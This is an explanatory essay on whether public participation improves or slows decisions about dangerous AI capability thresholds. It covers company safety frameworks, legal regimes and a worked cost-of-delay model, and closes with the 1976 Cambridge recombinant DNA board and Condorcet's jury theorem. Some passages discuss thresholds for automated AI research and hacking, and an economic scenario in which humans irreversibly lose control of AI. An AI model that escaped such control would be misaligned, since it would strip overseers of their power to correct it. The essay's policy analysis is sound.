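# Does public participation slow or improve decisions about dangerous AI capabilities?

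## Capability thresholds and the ways the public can take part

A handful of companies build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Since 2023 these companies have published safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and explain how the companies will test for them and respond to a positive result. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to name the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recount in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A decision about such a threshold can delay a release, restrict who may use a model or stop its training. It also determines how much risk the public bears in return for the model's benefits.

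The public has very little part in decisions about capability thresholds. Public participation means any process through which people other than officials, company staff and appointed experts influence a decision. Some advocates make the complementarity claim, that more participation makes decisions about dangerous technology safer, so there is no need to trade participation against safety. Sceptics reply that the decisions come too fast, are too technical, or depend on facts that nobody should publish. Much of the dispute arises because a single threshold involves several decisions and people have different ones in mind.

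### Thresholds, risk limits and red lines

A capability threshold is a level of ability that requires set safeguards, or a stop, once an AI model reaches it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one for chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Past that point, Anthropic screens requests with automated filters, limits exemptions to trusted users, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. OpenAI has a Critical threshold for hacking, and wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that its Astra model was the first to meet it. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously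 unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

Unlike either of those thresholds, a risk threshold sets a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Older industries use such limits routinely. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have one such failure per century on average. The UK's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

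A limit of this kind needs both a severity and a probability, and AI companies have so far specified only the severity. In xAI's framework it is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and in OpenAI's it is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found none that stated what probability of such a disaster the company would accept. Its example of a complete limit is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

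The gap is understandable, because aircraft engineers have long records of how parts fail, but nobody has a comparable record of terrorists using AI assistants. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but current risk estimates too unreliable to depend on, so they advise companies to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then traces how a model's capabilities could lead to harm and sets the capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed that limit. The same exercise identifies the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. Staff then test for the capability, which they can measure, and they can justify the threshold by pointing to the risk limit.

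Without that first step, capability becomes a loose stand-in for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capability threshold mostly captures the possibility of harm and misses changes in the outside world, such as who the likely attackers are. Companies also find it harder to justify their safeguards without a concrete accident scenario. OpenAI concedes part of this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The company treats the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, about a system's risks) as something to build towards, and acknowledges that it is hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

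A red line is a capability or behaviour that a company or government treats as unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Company frameworks only approximate this. Stelling and colleagues rank OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" at its Critical level among the four strongest pause commitments they found. But when Astra reached that level for hacking, OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards for its release, so the Critical level sets conditions for release rather than ruling it out. This difference affects public participation because a citizen can argue for a red line without knowing how well a filter works, but needs some understanding of the safeguards to judge a capability threshold.

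### Five decisions and who makes them

Talk of a model "crossing the threshold" folds together five decisions:

1. choosing how much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit (the risk tolerance)
2. writing a threshold that should keep risk within that tolerance
3. measuring a model against the threshold
4. acting when a model crosses it
5. reviewing the action afterwards

Choosing the risk tolerance is a matter of values. According to Koessler and colleagues, it involves deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Measuring capabilities is mostly technical work. Writing the thresholds, acting on them and reviewing them involve both value judgments and technical work.

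Anthropic, which scored highest for risk governance in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, sets out in some detail who does what. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is an oversight body separate from the board of directors.

| Decision | Who makes it at Anthropic | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the acceptable risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who judge whether benefits justify the risks | The board and the Trust must approve if the case rests heavily on the risks that competitors already pose |
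| Writing the threshold | The same two propose changes and the board approves them | The board consults the Trust; the public sees the new text by the day it takes effect |
| Measuring a model | Staff experts, who draft a risk report | Outside reviewers, whom Anthropic must use when a highly capable model's public report has significant redactions |
| Acting | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust receive the decision promptly afterwards |
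| Reviewing | Staff, in regular internal reviews | A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, leaving outcomes aside |

OpenAI's leadership is "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks," according to the framework that Stelling and colleagues read.

In practice the five decisions overlap, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research showed in 2026. The company considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with the automation of research as a plausible cause. This means two years of progress in one. If the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow eighty-one-fold (nine times nine) in a doubled year. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers noticed that the earlier wording could also have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity.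 Anthropic's version history (2026) also records that in February the company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked.

By November the measurement was in open dispute. On November 5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 9 Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain." On November 10 Anthropic told investors in a securities filing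 that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) observes that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's trajectory.

The November determination depended heavily on the words "or expects". Whoever wrote them influenced it more than most of the people who ran the tests did, and needed no access to a secret model to write them. Anyone who wants the public to have a say therefore has reason to look at the wording of thresholds before asking to take part in evaluations.

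Crossing this threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Version 3.4 attaches company plans to it, including ambitious security research, near-complete logging of internal AI development, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic declines to follow them unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It promises to delay as needed if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it may also pause in other cases.

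Companies also rewrite thresholds while models are approaching them. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the May version revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, after Astra had come near the Critical level for hacking. Some of these changes reflect ordinary learning, as the April clarification plainly did, but an outsider often cannot tell whether a company is applying what it has learned or loosening its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened several commitments between versions without stating a justification.

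Outside scrutiny has grown, and experts supply nearly all of it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessments may well improve the measurements, but they are not public participation, because the assessors take part as appointed experts.

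### What the law settles, and what it leaves to companies

Legislators have mostly built on the company frameworks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it puts stricter duties on the provider. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but regulators can know it early, so it is a reasonable first filter. Providers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they handle models that only their own staff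 use. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

Elected bodies have already taken part by setting procedures. They require companies to have a framework and, in California, to follow it. Companies still largely decide how much risk is too much, and a vaguely written framework is harder to violate.

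Few companies have asked anyone outside the industry how much risk they should tolerate. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies on 65 criteria, including whether a developer holds public consultations, or seeks guidance from regulators where available, when it sets its risk tolerance. Eleven companies scored zero on this criterion. Google DeepMind scored 10%, the mark for a bare acknowledgement, for mentioning high-quality research and information from industry forums, although neither is public consultation.

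The scores cover only written commitments, so a company that consulted people but didn't mention it in its framework would still get zero. They also predate the rewrite Anthropic published in February 2026, but the chain of approval in version 3.4 still runs from staff through executives to directors, trustees and expert reviewers, with no step for the public. Such a step has been possible in other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1983 safety goals as a case in which a regulator consulted the public about a limit on risk.

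### Forms of participation, from least power to most

The forms differ first in how easily the decision-maker can ignore the result. A survey is the easiest to ignore. Researchers ask a sample of people fixed questions, respondents cannot ask any in return, and the company or government can use or disregard the results as it likes. In an open consultation, the decision-maker publishes a draft and anyone may comment. Commenters can raise issues nobody had thought to ask about, and in some legal systems an agency that disregards serious comments risks losing in court. Those who comment tend to be people and companies with time and a stake in the decision.

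A stakeholder panel gives seats to the groups that a decision affects, and its members can usually see drafts and question staff over a longer period. Its terms determine its power, which can range from giving advice to vetoing a decision. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to let such panels inform the criteria for acceptable AI risk. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery to mirror the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. These are seldom legally binding, but a government or company that has promised in advance to adopt them, or to answer each one in public, will find them harder to disregard than survey results.

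A legislature can bind companies without their consent. The public acts through it indirectly, by electing its members and putting pressure on them between elections. In a referendum, voters decide for themselves, but the question has to be short enough to fit on a ballot paper. Where the constitution makes the result binding, even the legislature has to obey it.

The forms of participation with more power are not always the ones in which people understand the question better. A referendum has far more force than a survey, but in both, very many people answer a question somebody else wrote, and most have given it little time. An assembly gives a small number of people a great deal of time but weak formal powers. Governments can combine these forms, for instance by having an assembly draft a proposal that a parliament then debates. There is little practical knowledge about how to use any of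 these forms for AI. Many risk management standards urge companies to involve affected people, but Ziosi and colleagues find that systematic methods for doing so remain limited or underused. They class this as a problem of implementing a principle that is already settled.

### The trilemma, and the case against participation

The best-known statement in favour of combining participation with safety comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that develops new ways of governing technology. CIP describes a "transformative technology trilemma" between progress, participation and safety, in which each of three camps gives up one of them. Capitalist acceleration relies on markets, counts consumer choice as participation, and lets risks multiply. Authoritarian technocracy tries to keep advanced technology safe by restricting it to a few trusted people and denying the public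 a say. Shared stagnation spreads decisions widely but sacrifices progress, for example in nuclear power and medicine. CIP sees merits in all three camps, and thinks the technocratic approach may make a pandemic response easier to coordinate.

CIP objects that all three camps assume the trade-off exists before anyone has tested it. It proposes research into better methods of collective decision-making, including citizens' assemblies and online tools that look for statements on which opposing groups agree. In *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, also published by CIP, Siddarth writes that collective flourishing "requires all three" and asks for public input into risk assessments, who gets API access to models, and the speed of deployment, which are effectively threshold decisions.

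CIP does not claim that the conflict always disappears. It says that when trade-offs must be made, people should base them on material outcomes and good information about public preferences rather than preconceived assumptions. This position is more modest than the complementarity claim. Someone can agree that nobody has proved a general conflict between participation and safety, and still doubt that adding participation to a given decision will make it safer. CIP also says that many of the promising mechanisms exist in theory, but without data to show how well they work in different settings.

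Opponents of public participation argue that it is too slow, too hard to coordinate, or likely to produce worse decisions. CIP lists these objections, along with the worry that participation is itself dangerous, as assumptions of the technocratic camp, and gives total global surveillance and China's strict Covid controls as examples of that camp's approach. These examples are unflattering, but the objections do not depend on them. Few people call democracies authoritarian for leaving the licensing of individual reactors to specialists.

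Events at Anthropic give the sceptics stronger evidence than CIP does. METR could judge the risk report only because it had a private version and extensive non-public data, and Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published. A lay panel with the public version would have had much less information, and giving it the full version might create an information hazard, a risk from the spread of true information. Coordination is also a problem. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone applies equally to a public that can bind only the companies in its own country, because a well-run assembly there could slow the careful developers without affecting the rest. Speed is another concern, since Anthropic's newest model was one day old when the company announced that it had met the threshold for automated research.

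These objections are strongest against public participation in measuring a model or acting on the result. They are much weaker against participation in choosing how much risk to accept, because specialists have no special standing on that question. Knowing how a pathogen spreads does not tell anyone what chance of an outbreak is worth taking for faster medical research. Koessler and colleagues, who would give regulators the final word on risk thresholds, still call for a discussion of what society is willing to accept. A sceptic can accept all of this and still reply, with good reason, that even a carefully chosen risk tolerance protects nobody if the company releases the model before the public finishes choosing.

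## When a better decision is worth the wait

A slow decision can still be the right one to wait for, if it is enough of an improvement on the quick one. A small model helps to work out how much is enough. Suppose a company or government can decide at once, with probability p0 of getting it wrong. A participatory process would change that probability to p1 but take T months longer. An error costs L, and each month of waiting costs d. Participation then pays when

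(p0 − p1) × L > d × T

The left side is the expected harm that the better process avoids, and the right side is the price of waiting for it.

In an invented example, participation lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 0.20 (p0) to 0.14 (p1), and a wrong decision does 100 units of harm (L). Expected harm then falls from 20 units to 14, a gain of 6. Suppose the process takes four months. If the company keeps offering its model during that time, waiting might add 2 units of expected harm a month, roughly equivalent to a 2% monthly chance of the same 100-unit harm. Over four months that comes to 8 units, which outweighs the gain. If the company holds the model back instead, the main loss might be the benefits that users miss, say 0.5 units a month. That comes to 2 units over four months, leaving a net gain of 4.

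The people deliberating are no wiser or faster in the second case. Halving the process to two months without a hold would save 4, while adding a hold to the four-month process saves 6. In this example, the longest process worth running is three months if the activity continues and twelve if it stops. People who doubt that participation helps much can use the inequality to calculate how much it would need to help. A four-month process has to lower the error rate by more than eight percentage points if the activity continues, but by only a little over two if it stops.

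### The interim rule

An interim rule determines whether an activity continues, continues under limits, or stops while a decision is pending. Recent proposals for American law differ sharply on this. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, before public release. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, developers could deploy without penalty. Even if it finished on time, CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release. Khan (2026), in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that the requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

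Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) instead describes options that favor acting quickly. An agency could bar a developer from deploying further models until it corrects a violation, such as a missing independent evaluation. If a catastrophe looked imminent, the agency might immediately impose a provisional remedy, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The government has already taken roughly this approach with two of Anthropic's own models, acting first and facing objections later. Officials decided to limit the models' use, and the company then objected publicly, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*.

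The default outcome of a missed deadline also affects how people behave during the process. If the model is released by default, the developer has little reason to help the evaluator finish, and a public deliberation that runs late has no influence on the release. If the model is held indefinitely, its opponents gain from every extra hearing. A provisional hold that expires gives the agency a reason to hurry, but also gives the developer a reason to stall.

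Limiting a model's release is often better than releasing it fully or stopping it entirely. A company might offer the model only to vetted users, or block its most dangerous abilities, and so keep most of the benefits while removing most of the danger. Each month of waiting for a decision could then mean losing fewer benefits than under a full stop.

### What a hold still costs

A pause in AI development or public release doesn't stop every danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single AI developer that separates two kinds of hazard. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given ability, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of creating a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. A pause in development removes step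 hazard while it lasts, but state hazard keeps building because the existing models are still running. State hazard also keeps building during a pause in public release if the company's staff continue to use the new model.

A hold can also reduce risk without improving the decision, if researchers use the time to make later models safer. Gan values a month's pause at mA − w, where A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is roughly the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard during the pause. The paper's scenario covers the 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance at full speed that humans irreversibly lose control. A month's research removes about 8% of all later hazard, so a one-month pause at the start lowers the chance of losing control to about 72%. Under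 these assumptions, d is negative at the start, and a public deliberation could use the month without making the outcome less safe.

The result reverses near the end. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and so little capability growth remains, that a pause at the usual rate of safety research adds more risk than it removes. If safety research produces nothing useful, slowing development only prolongs exposure to the risk. In that case, permanent limits on research computing would raise the chance of catastrophe in the scenario by 5.4 percentage points. Gan took the main figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says they are not estimates.

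The forecasters themselves disagree that early months are worth most. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) favors saving the delay for late in the process, when more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Gan tests a version of this idea. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of what people learn early goes out of date, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to about month nine. With only one of those changes, it stays at or near the beginning. The best time to pause therefore depends on how well today's safety research carries over to later models.

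The public loses more during a hold if the company's rivals continue. Suppose the 2 a month in the worked example is the danger from the whole industry, and rivals account for three quarters of it. If one company stops, the public still bears 1.5 a month in danger, plus 0.5 in lost benefits. The total loss is 2 a month, the same as if every company continued.

A national hold does better, but only for a limited time. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted, because Chinese companies rely partly on learning from American models and algorithms. A four-month hold on the whole US industry would use a third of that year, and three would use all of it. Each delay for deliberation might seem acceptable alone, so a government that plans several should count them against the same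 lead. The group thinks an international agreement could gain years, perhaps decades.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a hold could also change how a company behaves afterwards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a rival's behaviour and a losing position both influenced how readily players chose unsafe development. If companies react similarly, one that pauses alone may take more risks later to recover its place. But the race was short and stylised, and these findings came from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered. They are a reason to design holds that cover competitors, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be.

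Finally, the cost of lost benefits depends on whose benefits count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching an AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day of causes that such an AI might prevent. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is often months or a few years, and longer when the initial danger is very high. The models count only people alive today, so anyone who also gives weight to future generations has more reason to wait. A decision about one model's release also rarely puts the end of ageing at stake. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more to lose from delay than the young and healthy. This matters for participation because it makes the value of d partly a question of fairness, which engineers cannot settle by measurement.

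### Choices that cannot be undone

So far L has been a single number, but the harm from an error depends on how quickly somebody can correct it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights, anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall them.

Making an irreversible choice now destroys what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher (1974) used the term in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considered whether to develop a wilderness when the benefits of keeping it were uncertain. Keeping the wilderness has this extra value because developers can still build later, whereas nobody can restore it once it is developed. Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

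Another invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Publishing a model's weights brings a benefit of 10 if the model is harmless and a loss of 20 if it isn't, and there is a 30% chance that it isn't. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so a simple calculation favours it. But if six months of testing would reveal whether the model is harmless, the company could wait, losing 1 in delayed benefits, and publish only if it is. The expected value would then be 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If the company waited the same time without learning anything, it would face the original gamble after losing 1 to the delay, for an expected value of 1 − 1 = 0. The chance to learn therefore adds 6 to the value of waiting.

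None of this requires public participation. Company staff could run those tests alone, and a citizens' assembly that learned nothing relevant in six months would create no quasi-option value. Irreversibility makes a slow process easier to justify, but only if the process has something to add.

The argument also assumes that people learn by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's result applies when information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. But much of what people know about AI came from building and using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models learning both by developing a technology, which is risky because people cannot undo it, and by waiting, which has a drawback because people are impatient. Restraint now preserves the option of halting later, but a complete stop prevents people from learning through development. The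 paper favours a speed limit that adapts as evidence arrives, and acknowledges that continued scaling of AI has taught people a great deal without significant harm so far.

The option of a partial release strengthens the case for an interim rule with limits. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need modifying when development can happen in degrees rather than all or nothing. A small release to vetted users is a partial step of this kind, because the company learns from real use and can still withdraw the model.

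Holds can become irreversible too. Bostrom lists a brief moratorium becoming a permanent ban as one way a pause might backfire. A hold keeps options open only if the people who imposed it are able and willing to lift it. Even then, people who die during the delay miss the benefits.

### When the technology gets there first

Deliberation is wasted if the event it was meant to prevent happens before a decision is reached. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

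Suppose a model has the same chance of crossing the threshold each month until it does, and takes 12 months on average. The probability that it crosses within T months is then 1 − e^(−T/12). A six-month process therefore has about a 39% chance of finishing too late, even though it takes only half the average time. If the average falls to six months, that chance rises to 63%.

In the worked example, participation was worth 6. If a decision that comes too late is worth nothing, a six-month process with a 39% chance of being overtaken is worth about 3.6. Six months of delay under a hold loses 3, so the process is still worthwhile, but only slightly. The longest worthwhile hold drops from twelve months to a little under seven. If the average time until crossing is six months, the six-month process is worth only 2.2, which is less than the 3 lost to delay.

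A hold prevents the company under review from crossing the threshold, so the remaining risk comes from rivals that the hold doesn't cover. Without a hold, the company itself may cross while the public is still discussing whether it should. The constant monthly risk is a simplification that probably understates the danger of waiting, since AI that speeds up AI research would make crossing more likely each month. But a late decision is seldom worthless, because it can still apply to the next model.

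Governments can shorten the wait by doing some of the work beforehand, and they can do this without predicting the month in which a threshold will matter. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise them to avoid heavy regulation now but build the capacity to regulate competently when the need becomes clear. They argue that regulating too early may lock in poor rules, and that waiting too long may leave regulators unable to govern meaningfully.

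### When more participation means more errors

The argument so far assumes that p1 is smaller than p0. If p1 is larger, the left side of the inequality is negative, and participation does more harm than good even if it takes no time. With p1 at 0.23, the net loss is 3 before counting any delay. This could happen if participants misunderstand the evidence, if organised interests capture the process, or if an added participant leaks a dangerous detail. Supporters of slowing AI have a similar worry. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* sets out how to prepare for pacing AI development, but its contributors aren't certain that the benefits outweigh the downsides, because a government might implement the rules badly.

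Uncertainty about p1 also weakens the case for a long process. Suppose participation has a two-thirds chance of lowering the error rate to 0.14 and a one-third chance of raising it to 0.23. The expected gain is then 3 rather than 6. If we ignore the chance of being overtaken, the longest worthwhile hold falls from twelve months to six.

A single error rate can also hide a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Suppose wrongly releasing a model causes 100 units of harm and wrongly withholding it causes 20. A cautious panel that makes the first mistake six percentage points less often, but the second thirty points more often, has not reduced the expected harm. Anyone who reports that participation made decisions "safer" should report the change in both error rates.

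Nobody has measured p0 or p1 for AI thresholds. That would require comparing similar decisions made with and without the public, then finding out which were mistakes, which is hard when the mistake is a rare catastrophe. T is the easiest quantity to estimate because researchers have timed participatory processes in other fields. The others rest on judgement. Gan reports that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, and Khan reports that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or the speed at which AI improves itself. Estimates of the overall danger also vary widely. The AI Futures Project's example uses 75%, while Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%.

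## How participation can improve a judgement about danger

Other fields offer some evidence on whether participation would improve decisions about AI thresholds. Participation might help because participants supply the values a decision depends on, know things that experts don't, or have no stake in the outcome. Their questions might also expose weak reasoning, and people may be more willing to comply with a decision they helped make. A good early test came in 1976, when a panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, judged whether some genetic experiments were too dangerous for their city.

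### The Cambridge review board

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared it might create dangerous microbes, and in 1974 many of them agreed to put off certain experiments. Participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, worked out precautions the next year, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained organisms, and also relied on weakened microbes that were unlikely to spread to humans.

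*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that Harvard used a newspaper's classified section to announce a public meeting about its planned P3 laboratory, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected on safety grounds, a local paper ran a cover story, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and decided to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

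The city manager chose nine residents and explained his choice in a letter to the council (Sullivan 1976). He had considered a panel of scientists, but scientists were the ones in dispute, and he doubted he could find any without preconceived views. He also rejected a mix of supporters and opponents, because they would try to sway the neutral members. The nine were the city's health commissioner, a doctor certified in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on urban and environmental policy at Tufts University. None did biological research, but several had medical experience, so they were lay people only in a limited sense.

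The board had two months to report, according to Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, but it needed more than four. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The council extended the moratorium by three months and then by another 30 days.

The board agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. These became law on February 7, 1977, when the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train all their staff, and include technicians and an outside resident on their safety committees. P3 experiments had to use bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory. Laboratories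 also had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect whether any survived in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses. The ordinance banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 and created a permanent city committee to oversee the rest. Vellucci, who had earlier demanded a "100 per cent guarantee" of safety, proposed a complete ban and voted for the ordinance after his proposal failed.

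Scientists on both sides praised the board. In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton quotes George Wald, who opposed the research, commending the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, had one reservation, that the rule about bacteria made the P3 conditions strict enough for P4 work. The chairman replied that the extra precaution was little trouble to researchers. The board had borrowed the idea for this precaution from a University of Michigan study.

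Fifty years on, the decision to allow the research looks right. Cambridge Day reported in June 2026 that there was no known public health crisis linked to recombinant research, in Cambridge or elsewhere, and that 130 biotechnology companies held permits in the city. It is less clear whether the extra conditions were necessary, since places with looser rules had no disaster either. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told the Crimson that the debate was almost all about accidental release and ignored bioterrorism.

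How much credit the board deserves depends on who would have decided without it. The NIH had already reached nearly the same answer, so the board improved only slightly on the experts' judgement. But the city council, not the NIH, controlled what Cambridge allowed. A majority of councillors had just voted to stop the work, and the mayor wanted to ban it. If a ban was the likely alternative, the board prevented a serious mistake.

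### Interests and values

The board's clearest advantage over the universities was independence. The board wrote in its report, which Scheffler quotes, that the "empathy factor" (concern that institutions would lose funds or researchers would leave) never entered its deliberations. AI companies have more at stake than Harvard did because they lose revenue if they decide against a release, whereas a panel of citizens would lose none.

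Citizens also have their own interests, however. People who live near a laboratory face much of the danger from an accident, while most of the patients who might benefit from its research live elsewhere, so a local panel has a reason to be too cautious. A national panel on AI might likewise ignore how its decision affects foreigners. If the company's conflict of interest is the only problem, a regulator or auditor that does not depend on the industry for money or information could solve it without involving the public.

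The argument from values is stronger, because it gives the public a role that an auditor can't fill. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) argues that when technical analysis informs public policy, the values used in it should reflect the public's. Tests of AI capabilities rarely give certain results, so somebody has to make a value judgement about how likely danger must be before the company withholds a model. In the earlier figures, wrongly releasing a model causes a loss of 100 units and wrongly withholding it causes a loss of 20. If the model is dangerous with probability q, the expected loss is 100q from releasing it and 20(1 − q) from withholding it. The company should therefore withhold the model once q exceeds 20/120, or about 17%.

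If people value the lost benefits at 50 instead of 20, the cut-off rises to 50/150, or about 33%. Two testers could agree that a model has a 25% chance of being dangerous and still disagree about releasing it because they weigh the two mistakes differently. Members of the public can help choose those weights without seeing the model or understanding the test. They can also choose them in advance and apply them to many models, which makes a slow process much easier to accommodate.

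### Outside knowledge and awkward questions

The people who work in a laboratory can tell experts how it actually runs. In the spring of 1976, as Scheffler recounts, members of Science for the People (a left-wing group of scientists) at MIT surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others. The survey drew attention to poor training and a lack of clean places to eat, which a national committee that ranks microbes by hazard could easily miss. The ordinance later made training compulsory and gave technicians a seat on the safety committees.

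For AI, the equivalent knowledge is mostly about the setting a model is released into. The person who runs a hospital's computer network knows how long security flaws go unfixed there, and so how much harm a model that finds flaws could do. Tests on the model alone can't reveal this. A citizens' assembly chosen by lottery would include few people with the relevant jobs, so a stakeholder panel is a better way to collect this knowledge. Neither group can contribute much on whether a model can help design a pathogen.

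Outsiders with no new information can still improve a decision by asking for reasons. The Cambridge board cross-examined experts on both sides, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, whereas Harvard's classified notice had not invited such questions. On a smaller scale, readers who spotted the ambiguity in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research did something similar using only the published text. Publication therefore achieves part of what advocates want from participation.

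This mechanism is weaker when the reasons depend on secret test results, because the panel can't check them. Even when the evidence is public, a panel may side with the better speaker. Cambridge Day notes that the scientists who favoured the research had both the more polished argument and the data on their side, so we can't tell from the board's correct verdict which of the two persuaded it.

### When many judgements beat one

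Another argument for participation relies on numbers alone. The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that n people (an odd number) vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then the sum of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

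for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and it approaches certainty as the group grows.

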